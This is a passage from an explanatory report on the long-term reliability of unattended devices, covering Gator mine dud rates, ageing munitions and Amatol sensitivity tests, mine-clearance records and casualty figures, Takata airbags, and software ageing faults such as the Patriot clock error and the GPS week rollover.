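Arming is a weaker point, and it depends on the ground. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. RAAMs and ADAMs will not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of impact. Mines can break apart on concrete or asphalt, and rocks or vegetation can stop an antipersonnel mine's tripwires from spreading. According to Army manuals, sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces all make self-destructing mines less reliable. Mines in the same field land on similar ground, so many can fail together. The 67,000 mines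 tested at one proving ground would not show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Whether a dud can still kill

An armed mine with a working battery can still detect a victim and explode. A mine that never armed or whose battery has died should not detect anyone, but it still contains explosive. Someone who finds a mine in a field cannot easily tell which condition it is in.

There is little evidence on how dangerous the last two conditions are. In one Gator test, an antitank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. CMS employees told GAO that they had seen what they thought were Gator duds explode with no apparent cause more than a year after the war. They guessed that the desert heat had set off the mines. The batteries should have died long before, so if the employees identified the mines correctly, either some batteries lasted far too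 long or the explosions did not need battery power. These are recollections, and nobody seems to have examined the remains. A rough-handling test like the one Norwegian researchers gave to unarmed bomblets would provide better evidence.

Disposal experts treat Gator duds in either condition as dangerous. Their procedure is to wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a safety margin of about half that time, and then normally to blow the mine up where it lies.

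Protocol II sets separate limits for mines that fail to self-destruct and mines that still work. If all 27,535 antipersonnel Gators had activated and only just met the limits, about 2,750 would have failed to self-destruct, but only about 28 would still have worked as mines after 120 days. The 841 that CMS reported could therefore have come from a weapon that complied with the treaty, though a farmer or clearance team would still have had to deal with each one.

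### The Pentagon's objections

In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the Department of Defense (2002) called the CMS data questionable. It cited the impossible RAAM count, the confused names, and CMS's claim that someone had used landmines to attack an aircraft, which it said is not how mines work in war. It also argued that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so made the mines look less reliable, and that one war was too narrow a basis for judging them.

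GAO dropped the aircraft example and clarified some wording, but it rejected the main criticism. It replied that almost all its data came from the Pentagon, and that an earlier Army study had used the same CMS figures to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield. As with the bomblets, the Pentagon had offered no alternative count.

The objection about RAAMs is correct, and GAO should have given the sum for Gators separately instead of relying on the total of 1,977, but this does little to weaken the Gator figure. The complaint about confusing mines with other munitions does not affect that figure, because CMS listed mines and other munitions separately. The Pentagon could have answered more convincingly by releasing its prewar test records for the Gator, RAAM and ADAM, which GAO did not receive.

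The Pentagon's claims about casualties had better support. The services attributed 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the war to mines, and none to US mines. They could not identify the type of mine in 46 of the 81 cases, so US mines may have been involved in some of them, though there is no evidence that they were.

Self-destructing mines are also much less persistent than the older kind, which can stay active for years. Even if 5% fail to self-destruct, most of those should lose power within four months. CMS reported destroying about 350,000 landmines on the battlefield and in Iraqi stores, so the American duds were well under 1% of the total. This is a good argument for preferring self-destructing mines to conventional ones, but it holds whether the failure rate is 5% or 0.01%.

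Many American officers did not trust the self-destruct mechanism to keep their own soldiers safe. Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many had privately said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations. Part of the problem was that even a mine that works perfectly is dangerous until its timer runs out. In 1991 some US units advanced into Gator minefields without knowing they were there.

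### Policy and use up to 2026

Presidential directives in 1996 and 1998 aimed to end American use of antipersonnel mines, including self-destructing ones, outside Korea by 2003. In 2002 the Pentagon told GAO that it would miss its deadlines. President Biden announced in 2022 that the United States would follow many provisions of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which it has never joined, but in 2024 he allowed their use in Ukraine. A Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 lifted the American prohibition on antipersonnel mines, according to Amnesty International USA. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) describes the memo as permitting their use in any conflict zone.

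In March 2026, about a month into the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian state media reported that aircraft had dropped "explosive packages" near the city of Shiraz and that several people had died. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded that photographs appeared to show American Gator antitank mines, but CBS News said it could not verify the images (*U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*). The munitions database OSMP (2026) identifies one mine as a BLU-91/B, the antitank Gator, with a square adaptor that shows it came from an air-dropped bomb. A Canadian activist travelling with Iranian officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he saw four mines in a village where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had died.

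The evidence that the mines are Gators is fairly strong, but the evidence of who dropped them is more circumstantial. The United States is the only country in the war known to own Gators, but US Central Command declined to say whether it had used them. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens ?* (2026) says Iran could have planted real mines, copies or dummies as propaganda, but considers Iranian access to such mines unlikely. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the campaign to ban landmines, concludes only that US forces "may have used" Gators.

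The reported use may have had little to do with the policy change, which concerned antipersonnel mines, because the photographs show only antitank mines. But standard Gator bombs contain both kinds, and an analyst quoted by Common Dreams suggested that people might not have found the antipersonnel mines yet.

None of these accounts gives the number of duds or the number of mines dropped, so they provide no failure rate. A photograph of a mine on the ground does not show that it failed, because its timer may have had up to 15 days left to run. The mine in the reported death may also have worked as designed, since witnesses said the man had picked it up, and antitank mines can have devices that set them off when disturbed. Any of these mines still there by mid-April would have been a dud, and its battery should have been dead by late July. A survey of the village after those dates could test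 both of the Pentagon's reliability figures if investigators could also establish how many mines had fallen. If the mines came from the stock the United States held in 2002, they were at least 24 years old.

Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, reports that in a May 2026 test an unmanned version of the Volcano laid two minefields in Michigan without human assistance. One Volcano load can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres (13 hectares). Ten full loads would leave about one dud at the Pentagon's claimed rate, but about 190 to 480 at the rate in the Army's manual. If removing the crew makes mines easier to lay, armies may lay more of them and leave more duds, even at the same failure rate.

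## Ageing munitions and the records of mine clearance

A landmine that nobody triggers or clears can stay in the ground for decades, far longer than any acceptance test lasts. Davies, Hartshorn and colleagues reported in *Scoping Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines* (2010) that most of the mines then threatening people were more than 50 years old and that many had been in the ground for at least 30 years. They also found very little research on how ageing affects mines. *Studying the Effects of Aging* (2024) quotes a 2019 report from a demining centre in Geneva that still described most information on the subject as "anecdotal, rather than systematically compiled".

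Disposal experts have mostly relied on caution. King explains in *As Mines Grow Old* that they presume deteriorated ammunition is less stable than sound ammunition. A few examples support this presumption, such as explosives that form very sensitive compounds, and the experts' general rule is to assume the worst when in doubt. But King adds that clearance teams still use techniques and equipment as though old mines were new.

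### Which parts of a mine decay

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers from James Madison University in Virginia and King's consultancy studied mines in Cambodia, Jordan and the Falkland Islands, taking some apart to analyse them. The university's *JMU Research Sharpens Global Landmine Removal Practices* (2011) reported that the study contradicted the usual belief that ageing mines become more likely to go off at the slightest disturbance. The result makes mechanical sense, although a university announcing its own research may overstate it, and three countries cannot represent every mine and soil.

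In a typical pressure mine, a footstep pushes down a plate, which releases a spring-loaded striker. The striker hits a detonator, which sets off the main charge. If any of these parts fails, the mine does not explode, so most kinds of decay disarm it, though a few can make it more dangerous.

| Part | Common cause of decay | Usual effect | Possible added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and striker | Rust | The striker sticks or hits too weakly | A rusted catch could release a cocked striker |
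| Rubber seals | Heat and age | Water reaches the detonator | Water starts reactions between explosives and metal |
| Plastic case | Sunlight and heat | The case cracks and lets in water | A brittle cover may give way under a lighter load |
| Wooden case | Rot and insects | The case collapses and the parts separate | A sagging lid may press on the fuze |
| Detonator | Moisture | It no longer fires | Some detonator compounds react with copper to form very sensitive ones |
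| Battery | Gradual loss of charge | An electronic fuze stops working | The explosive remains, with no outward sign of its condition |

These effects follow from how common mines work and from ordinary chemistry. The table does not show how often each one happens, and published counts are scarce.

Climate affects which part fails first. Hot, wet soil in Cambodia rusts steel and rots wood. Steel lasts longer in Jordan's dry ground, but sunlight makes exposed plastic brittle. The Falklands are wet but cold, and cold slows chemical reactions. The average temperature is about 28 °C in Phnom Penh and about 6 °C in Stanley, the Falklands' capital. By the Arrhenius rule, a reaction with an activation energy between 0.5 and 1.0 electronvolts would run about five to 21 times as fast in Phnom Penh as in Stanley. Thirty years in the Falklands would age an explosive about as much as 1.5 to 6.5 years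 in Cambodia.

Temperature explains only part of how mines age, because rust also depends on water, air, salt and acidity. *A Pedological Approach to Landmine Aging*, by Hartshorn, Vallotton and colleagues, therefore uses soil science to study the problem. Two mines from the same factory can age very differently on opposite sides of a hill.

### Amatol from wartime munitions

A mine with a rusted striker may still contain a working explosive, and some explosives become easier to set off with age. Amatol is a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate that armies used in both world wars because it was cheaper than pure TNT. *Increased impact sensitivity in ageing high explosives* (Novik and Christensen, 2024) reports tests of Amatol from German munitions that members of the public had found in Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. The munitions all dated from before May 1945, and Novik cut them open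 with small explosive charges. The study used samples from five of the more than 20 objects that might have contained Amatol.

The researchers put a small heap of each explosive between two steel cylinders and dropped a weight on it. If the sample reacted, they dropped the next weight from slightly lower, and if not, from slightly higher. Repeating this gives an estimate of the impact energy that causes a reaction half the time. The accepted value for Amatol is 30 joules, about the energy of a 5-kilogram weight falling 61 centimetres. Newly made TNT gave 29.8 joules on the same machine, which suggests the machine was working properly.

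| Sample | Source | Energy for a 50% chance of reaction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as found | Artillery shell in a lake | Probably over 98 J | No estimate |
| A, after drying | The same shell | 11.0 J | 8.3–13.1 J |
| B | Aerial bomb on land | 7.5 J | 3.5–9.3 J |
| C | Artillery shell on land | 31.6 J | 28.7–35.9 J |
| D | Mortar shell on land | 13.5 J | 4.9–19.1 J |
| E | Mortar shell on land | 15.4 J | 12.1–19.1 J |

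Only sample C matched the accepted value. Once dry, the other four samples reacted at about half that energy or less. A 5-kilogram weight falling 15 centimetres was enough to make sample B react.

Sample A was 22% water when Novik extracted it, and only one of ten drops at the machine's maximum energy made it react. After drying, it needed about a ninth of that energy to react. Amatol contains ammonium nitrate, which absorbs water readily, and it may not detonate at all when wet. A shell could therefore be almost inert at the bottom of a lake but become dangerous after somebody lifts it out and the filling dries.

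Novik and Christensen could not establish why the samples were so sensitive. They cite earlier work in which damp Amatol reacted with copper and its alloys to form dangerously sensitive compounds. Amatol in contact with iron can produce a brown, oily substance that ignites at 67 °C. Manufacturers painted the insides of shells to keep the explosive away from the metal, but paint can deteriorate over 80 years.

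The study is good evidence that some old Amatol is more sensitive than reference values suggest, but weaker evidence that ageing is the cause, because nobody tested these samples when they were new. Some of the difference may come from impurities in wartime production, or from the mixture itself. Novik and Christensen cite a 1937 study in which fresh mixtures of similar proportions were as sensitive as picric acid, which is slightly more sensitive than TNT. That alone would not explain a fourfold difference, but it makes 30 joules a doubtful baseline.

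The test used loose, crushed explosive and counted any decomposition as a reaction, whereas a bomb's steel case protects the filling. The 7.5 joules for sample B is therefore not the energy that would explode the whole bomb. Even so, disposal officers had judged all five objects safe to move, relying on published values that were too high for four of them.

### Why a mixture of inert and sensitive munitions is harder to handle

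*Study of the Properties of 100 Years-Old Aged Explosive Compounds* (2024) reported more reassuring results for munitions from the First World War. The samples, which included TNT and picric acid, still held their energy but had not become more sensitive to friction or impact, and at least one still detonated normally. Both studies may be right, because the older samples were not Amatol, and the ammonium nitrate in Amatol may explain the difference.

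Moisture can also make one explosive less sensitive to impact and another more sensitive. *Impact Sensitivity Tests* (Collet, 2024) compared samples at 45% and 90% relative humidity. The energy needed for a 50% chance of reaction rose from 15 joules to over 100 for TNT, but fell from 12 to 6 for RDX, another common military explosive. Collet had not expected the RDX result and warned that how the samples were humidified could bias the test. TNT humidified in the test apparatus still needed 79 joules after returning to room humidity, but TNT humidified in bulk needed only 14. The new TNT in the Norwegian study needed about twice as much energy as Collet's at ordinary humidity, so results from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

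A field of old munitions may therefore contain some that are inert, some that work as well as when they were new and a few that are easier to set off. If every item were very sensitive, people would know to leave them all alone, but in a mixture, handling some items safely can mislead people about the rest. Suppose one old shell in 100 will explode when somebody picks it up. A scrap collector who picks up 50 has about a 61% chance of avoiding an explosion and may conclude that all the shells are inert.

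Disposal teams face a less extreme version of the problem. They have to handle every item as if it were one of the few sensitive ones, so clearing a minefield stays slow and expensive even if ageing has made most of the items harmless.

### Takata airbag inflators

Ammonium nitrate was also the propellant in the airbag inflators that led to the largest car recall in US history. An inflator is a small metal canister that fills the airbag with gas in a crash, so it may sit unused for 20 years and then have to work once. In some older inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, the propellant burned so fast that the canister burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, where the recall covers about 67 million inflators.

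NHTSA concluded in May 2016, after three independent investigations, that time, moisture and fluctuating high temperatures together broke down the propellant. It then scheduled an expanded recall by the cars' age and climate. The first stage covered cars up to model year 2011 in the hottest and most humid areas, including Florida and Puerto Rico, up to 2008 in a middle zone, and up to 2004 in the coolest states. NHTSA in effect treated five years in Florida as comparable to 12 in the coolest states.

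A test of new inflators would not reveal that the risk of bursting rises with age, as in the Weibull model with k above 1. In June 2016 NHTSA warned that some ageing inflators in Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003, which also had a manufacturing defect, had as much as a 50% chance of bursting in a crash.

Carmakers accepted Takata's inflators partly because of its test reports, but in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud for giving them false data. The inflators are therefore an imperfect example of a device that passed honestly reported tests and then aged badly. The fraud helps explain why carmakers bought them, but not why the risk depended on where the cars had been kept.

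### How clearance teams find mines and release land

Clearance teams rarely have a list of mine locations comparable to a carmaker's list of recalled vehicles, so they first have to work out where to search. The United Nations' International Mine Action Standards divide this work into stages. In a non-technical survey, staff study military records and accident reports and interview local people, usually without entering the suspected area. In a technical survey, people, machines or dogs enter part of the area to confirm whether it contains mines and where the mined ground ends. Teams then fully search only the ground where a hazard remains likely.

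Survey can rule out a lot of land. The Mines Advisory Group (MAG) page *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) reports that 1,114 square kilometres were released for use in 2024. MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025) reports that only 175 square kilometres were physically cleared that year. The figures come from different monitoring projects, but they suggest that teams fully searched only about a sixth of the land they released.

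Most searches still rely on metal detectors. Many mines have plastic cases, and their only metal is a small spring or firing pin, so operators have to set the detector to respond to tiny pieces of metal. It then also responds to nails, wire, cartridge cases and shell fragments, and a deminer has to investigate each signal as if it were a mine. The RAND study *Alternatives for Landmine Detection* (MacDonald, Lockwood and colleagues, 2003) reports that deminers in Cambodia dug up more than 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, of which only about 0.3% were mines or other explosive devices.

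Lowering a detector's sensitivity would reduce false alarms but miss more mines. Ageing could make this choice harder, because a spring that has rusted away gives a weaker signal while the explosive beside it may still work. This is a practical reason for King's complaint that clearance methods treat old mines as new.

Before declaring land clear, a team must remove or destroy all explosive hazards within a specified area and to a specified depth. The standards have suggested a depth of at least 13 centimetres when there is no better information about the mines' depth. Land can therefore be declared clear even if a mine remains one metre outside the boundary or below the specified depth. The standards also allow for some residual risk after a team has made "all reasonable effort", which means that further work would take too many resources for its likely result.

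Searching part of a cleared field again provides little evidence that the field is free of mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines in 2025, or about one mine per 1,400 square metres. At that density, a ten-hectare field would contain about 71 mines. If the first team had left all 71 in place and inspectors searched 1% of the field again in randomly chosen spots, there would be about a 49% chance that they would find none.

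Confidence in cleared land therefore has to come mainly from how the team worked. Supervisors can test each detector on a buried test piece before work starts, watch the search, and repeat any section where somebody took a shortcut. That confidence resembles the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, because checking the cleared land provides too little evidence on its own.

*Explosive Ordnance*, from the UN's disaster risk agency (UNDRR), warns that floods can uncover buried munitions and carry them into cleared areas. A clearance certificate that was correct when signed may therefore be wrong after a flood.

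### Clearing the Falkland Islands

Argentine forces laid mines across the Falklands during the 1982 war with Britain. British soldiers began to lift them soon after the fighting ended but stopped after several were injured, and the authorities fenced off the remaining minefields. A British-funded programme ran from October 2009 to November 2020, ending 38 years after the war. Its teams dealt with 122 mined areas and destroyed roughly 10,000 mines.

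Conditions for clearing mines from the Falkland Islands were unusually good. Few people live there, fences kept them out of the minefields, the government was stable and had money, and Argentina had handed over many of its minefield records. The work still took 11 years. At Yorke Bay, near Stanley, wind had moved the sand dunes since 1982, so a mine could lie far deeper than the soldiers had placed it, and teams had to dig up and sift large amounts of sand.

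The age of the mines was still a concern late in the programme. In March 2019, almost 37 years after the war, King examined Argentine and Israeli-made mines from the islands to see whether their fuzes and explosives still worked and what their condition meant for the people handling them. The programme's records show how long it took to remove the hazard, but they do not give a failure rate, because most of the mines had no self-destruct mechanism and were supposed to stay active.

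### Casualties, clearance and funding in *Landmine Monitor 2026*

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to *Landmine Monitor 2026*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published on 24 November 2026. Of these, 1,955 were killed, 4,930 were injured and the fate of 44 is unknown (The Insider, *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, 2026). The total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again, and the 2025 figure was 10% higher than the 2024 figure.

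According to Human Rights Watch, 5,078 of the casualties were civilians, which is 84% of those whose status was known and 73% of all casualties. Half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

The rise in casualties does not show that old mines are becoming more dangerous. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) reports that improvised mines caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war are laying mines, had the most casualties, with 1,891. Syria came second with 1,602, an increase of more than 50% in a year. In the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a Monitor author attributes the Syrian increase to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

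Syria shows why casualties are an unreliable guide to failure rates. The number of victims there could rise by half without any change in the mines, because more people were walking among them. Casualties can also fall while the mines remain just as dangerous, if people flee or learn which fields to avoid.

Clearance slowed in 2025 as casualties rose. Mine Action Review recorded 162.88 square kilometres cleared that year, about 7% less than in 2024, and a 12% fall in the number of antipersonnel mines destroyed. Its counts sometimes differ from those of the Landmine Monitor, a separate project. For 2024, Mine Action Review gave 131,190 mines destroyed, while Human Rights Watch (2025) cited the Monitor's figure of 105,640. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the Monitor also recorded a fall in the amount of land cleared or otherwise released in 2025. At least 65 countries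 and other areas have known or suspected minefields.

Minefields can last much longer than donors' interest in clearing them. Funding for mine clearance was stable in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), but five donors provided 62% of it and Ukraine received 28%. Funding fell for Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia, and a US freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes around the world.

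Croatia announced in March 2026 that it had met its clearance obligations, and Oman did so in 2025. But five European countries have left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, and The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million of them. If Poland stores these mines for decades without laying any, it will still have a problem with ageing stock.

### How far the comparison with newer devices goes

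Records of newer devices are likely to be lost too. Haste and secrecy in war probably explain the US Air Force's unrecorded Gator missions in 1991 and Israel's silence about its bomblets in Lebanon, and they can affect records of drones as easily as those of mines. Modern devices can record their own positions, so records could also improve, but only if the data survive and the army shares them with clearance teams. The evidence of lost records is solid for mines, but applying it to drones relies on a fairly strong analogy.

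The burden of mines often falls on people who had no part in the decision to use them. Britain paid to clear the mines that Argentina laid in the Falklands, and most of the people hurt by mines are civilians. An operator who loses little when a device fails has less reason to prevent the failure. The same incentive could affect any device left unattended in a public place, but its strength depends on the law. Takata and the carmakers had to pay for replacements and compensation, and Takata went bankrupt, whereas an army that lays mines rarely faces anything similar.

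A drone without power cannot fly, search or select a target, so its limited battery life prevents it from remaining an autonomous threat for 40 years, as a mechanical mine can. But a device with solar panels may recharge, and any explosive on board may stay dangerous to touch long after the battery is dead, as with a self-deactivating mine.

An operator may also be able to recall a newer device or switch it off remotely. No one can do this with an ordinary buried mine, so clearance records don't show how well it would work. The recall of Takata airbag inflators is a better guide. Carmakers knew which models had the inflators, governments had lists of registered owners, and dealers replaced the parts for free, yet millions of cars still had the old inflators years later. A remote command avoids the trip to the dealer, but it needs a working receiver and power, which the devices that have failed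 may lack.

A lost device could be harder to find if it moved after release. Mines mostly stay where they land unless floods or shifting sand carry them away. If a device could be anywhere within five kilometres of its last known position, the search area would be about 79 square kilometres, nearly half the area that mine clearance teams cleared worldwide in 2025. A large drone lying in the open would be far easier to spot than a buried mine, so the search might take days instead of years. It could take much longer in a forest, a city or the sea. Nobody has several decades of clearance records for such devices.

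## Software that outlives the conditions it was written for

A program can start to fail after years of working correctly, even though its code has not changed. Counters reach their limits, rounding errors grow, and a program that reserves memory without releasing it eventually uses it all up. Outside the device, security certificates expire, mobile networks shut down and roads change.

Some of these faults depend on how long a device has been switched on, and a restart clears them. Others depend on the date or an outside service, so restarting does not help. All are systematic failures, so devices that started at the same time can fail at the same time, and a date-dependent fault can affect every copy worldwide on one day.

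### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When a Patriot radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it would be next. The system then searched only the range gate, a small window around that point. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

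The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* calculates that the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. Each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and the loss grew to about a third of a second.

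| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The system could no longer track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times that far. The distances in the table assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large for the system to track the missile.

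Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by a third of a second, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. He reports that programmers added a more accurate time conversion while adapting Patriot to fast missiles, but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. Suppose two pulses came one second apart after 100 hours. Using the old conversion for both would make the calculated interval wrong by about a millionth of a second. Using the old conversion for the first pulse and the new one for the second would make the calculated interval 1.34 seconds.

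GAO does not mention this partial correction, and Skeel does not say who told him about it. But the correction would explain why such a small error mattered, which GAO's account leaves unclear. If Skeel is right, the rounding error was harmless until the software was partly corrected.

The designers intended Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to operate for only a few hours in one place, so that the enemy could not find it. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so doing this every few hours would have prevented the shift from becoming serious.

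The Army had evidence of the fault two weeks before the attack. It came from Israeli commanders, who had attached data recorders to their batteries. US commanders had not, because they feared that the recorders might cause a shutdown. On 11 February the office in charge of Patriot received the Israeli data, which showed that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought such long runs were unusual, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

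*Proactive management of software aging*, by Castelli, Harper and colleagues, states that operators were advised to restart the system every eight hours and failed to do so. GAO's account contradicts this and is more reliable, because GAO interviewed the officials and examined the software. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, blames weak contact between soldiers and programmers. That seems fair, since the soldiers knew how long the batteries were running and the programmers knew what long runs did to the clock.

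To show the failure, a test would have had to run for about 20 hours without a restart, until the system lost a target as fast as a Scud. Shorter tests would not have shown it, however many the Army ran. A thousand four-hour tests would total 4,000 hours, but the window would never have shifted by more than about 10%. A recorder could have revealed the shift after eight hours of continuous running. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long runs.

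Correct software would have let the battery engage the Scud, but it might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a directive (Federal Register, 2015) that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous running. Each of the aircraft's four main generator control units has a software counter that overflows after that time and puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If maintenance staff had switched on all four units at the same time, all four would shut down at the same time, even in flight. The agency said this could lead to loss of control of the aircraft.

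The directive does not explain the 248-day figure, but it matches the limit of a common type of counter. A signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second reaches its maximum, about 2.147 billion, after 248.6 days.

Having four units protects an aircraft if one wears out, but not if the same code reaches the same limit in all four. Staff could have reduced the danger by switching the units on at different times. The FAA instead ordered airlines to turn off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of labour and cost $85 each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with new software.

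An ordinary test would have had to run for 248 days without a power cut to reveal the fault. If testers had suspected the counter, they could have set it just below its limit and seen the result in minutes. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, but only after the aircraft had entered service.

### The GPS rollover of 2019

GPS satellites broadcast the date partly as a week number. According to *GPS Week Number Rollover*, a US government page, the main civil signal has ten binary digits for this number, so it returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It did so in August 1999 and on 6 April 2019. At the 2019 rollover, a receiver that did not allow for this would have set its date back to 1999.

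Some receivers count the 1,024 weeks from the date of their firmware, the software built into the device. RNT Foundation's *The GPS Week Number will reset to zero at 23:59:42 UTC* (2019) reproduces an official notice explaining that such a receiver has its own rollover 1,024 weeks after that date. All units with the same firmware can therefore fail on the same day, a date that has no significance for other receivers.

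On the day of the 2019 rollover, the National Weather Service warned that about 20 of 45 automated weather stations on American coasts were likely to stop transmitting (*Temporary NWS NDBC Outages for some C-MAN Stations*, 2019). Engineers had found the problem only two months earlier. According to the science magazine Eos, they serviced ten stations in time but could not reach another 19. The weather service expected to finish repairs around the end of November.

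The rollover also stopped four of six unattended research stations in Antarctica (Coyle, Clauer and colleagues, 2021, *The impact and resolution of the GPS week number rollover*). The stations run on solar power, study space weather and send their data by satellite to a university in Virginia. On 6 April one station missed its daily transmission, and the next day none could connect. Restarting software on the university's server seemed to solve the problem. The stations then shut down for the polar winter as usual, and their operators realised only in November that something was seriously wrong.

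Each station has a watchdog, a program that restarts the station if a satellite connection hangs. The watchdog calculated the waiting time by subtracting the start time from the current time. Its programmers had allowed for a missing GPS time but not a wrong one. When GPS set the clock back by 19.6 years, the calculated wait became negative, and the watchdog would not have acted for almost two decades.

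In January 2020 a team flew to one of the stations for about 30 minutes. They could not disconnect the GPS antenna in the cold, so they cut its cable and restarted the station, which was back in contact before they landed at the South Pole. For the other stations, the operators wrote a script to log in and disable the GPS software as soon as a station came back on the following October. This would take about 70 seconds, and they estimated that GPS would reset the clock after about 90. The script worked on the first station that made contact, and the operators then installed corrected software.

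An ordinary test of a receiver built just after August 1999 would have had to run for nearly 20 years to reach the rollover, but a simulator that broadcasts a later date can show within minutes how the receiver behaves. *GPS Testing Notice Concerning the GPS Week Number Rollover* announced a test of older receivers for February 2019, two months before the event. But in a Federal Register notice, the GPS programme office acknowledged that it did not know what software was in every receiver in use. Testing the receiver alone would also have missed the Antarctic failure, which happened in a different program that used the receiver's date.

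The Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *Safety Bulletin 13* (2019) told ship operators that the rollover should pose minimal risk if they had installed their equipment after August 1999 or updated it regularly. The Antarctic stations were newer than that but still failed. The FAA expected no trouble for aviation receivers that met the official specifications, yet Coyle and colleagues cite a report that the rollover delayed or cancelled at least 30 flights. The FAA's expectation and the report could both be correct if the affected equipment did not meet the specifications.

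These cases show that such faults occur in real systems, including expensive ones that experts have tested. They do not show how common the faults are, because people investigate failures and rarely write about a counter that was large enough. A rate can be calculated for the American coastal network, where 29 of 45 stations (64%) had the fault, counting the ten that engineers serviced in time and the 19 they could not reach. But stations in one network probably share equipment, so this is closer to one observation than to 45 and is weak evidence about other GPS devices.

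### Software ageing and planned restarts

Engineers use the term "software ageing" for errors that build up while a program runs. Typical causes are memory that a program never releases, files it leaves locked, damaged data and accumulated rounding errors. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed deliberately stopping such programs and restarting them in a clean state, preferably at quiet times. They tried this at AT&T on a system that collected telephone billing data, and worked out when a restart prevents more downtime than it causes.

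Restarting helps only if the hazard rises with running time. Suppose a program's time to failure follows the Weibull model with a characteristic life of 60 days. Without restarts, it has a 63% chance of failing within 60 days, whatever its shape parameter k. Restarting it every ten days reduces that chance to about 15% if k is 2, but makes no difference if k is 1.

Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998), in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, looked for software ageing in a network of Unix computers at Duke University. They recorded memory and other resource use every 15 minutes for about 53 days, and restarted any machine that failed. Three machines had no outages. The researchers linked 12 outages on four other machines to resources running out.

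A restart did not remove the underlying cause. One machine ran out of swap space, the disk space used when memory is full, on days 1, 20 and 50. A file server failed four times, and each time another computer failed between a few minutes and six hours later, so these eight failures may represent only four independent events.

The researchers inferred the probable causes from which resource was nearly exhausted just before each failure, and they left out failures that showed no such sign. Their results are good evidence that ageing happens and recurs, but they do not show what share of all failures it causes or how many a planned restart would have prevented. Castelli and colleagues estimated that planned restarts would significantly improve the availability of groups of IBM servers, but this estimate came from mathematical models. The servers could also pass work to one another during restarts,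 whereas a device working alone has to stop.

A short stop could matter for a device that must always be ready. A Patriot battery that restarted every eight hours would have been out of action for at most 90 seconds each time, or about 0.3% of the time, but a missile might have arrived during a restart. Two batteries covering the same area could have restarted at different times. An unattended device also needs something to trigger the restart, and the Antarctic watchdog failed because it relied on the same clock as the rest of the station. Coyle and colleagues recommend a separate hardware timer that only counts forward.

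### Losing support

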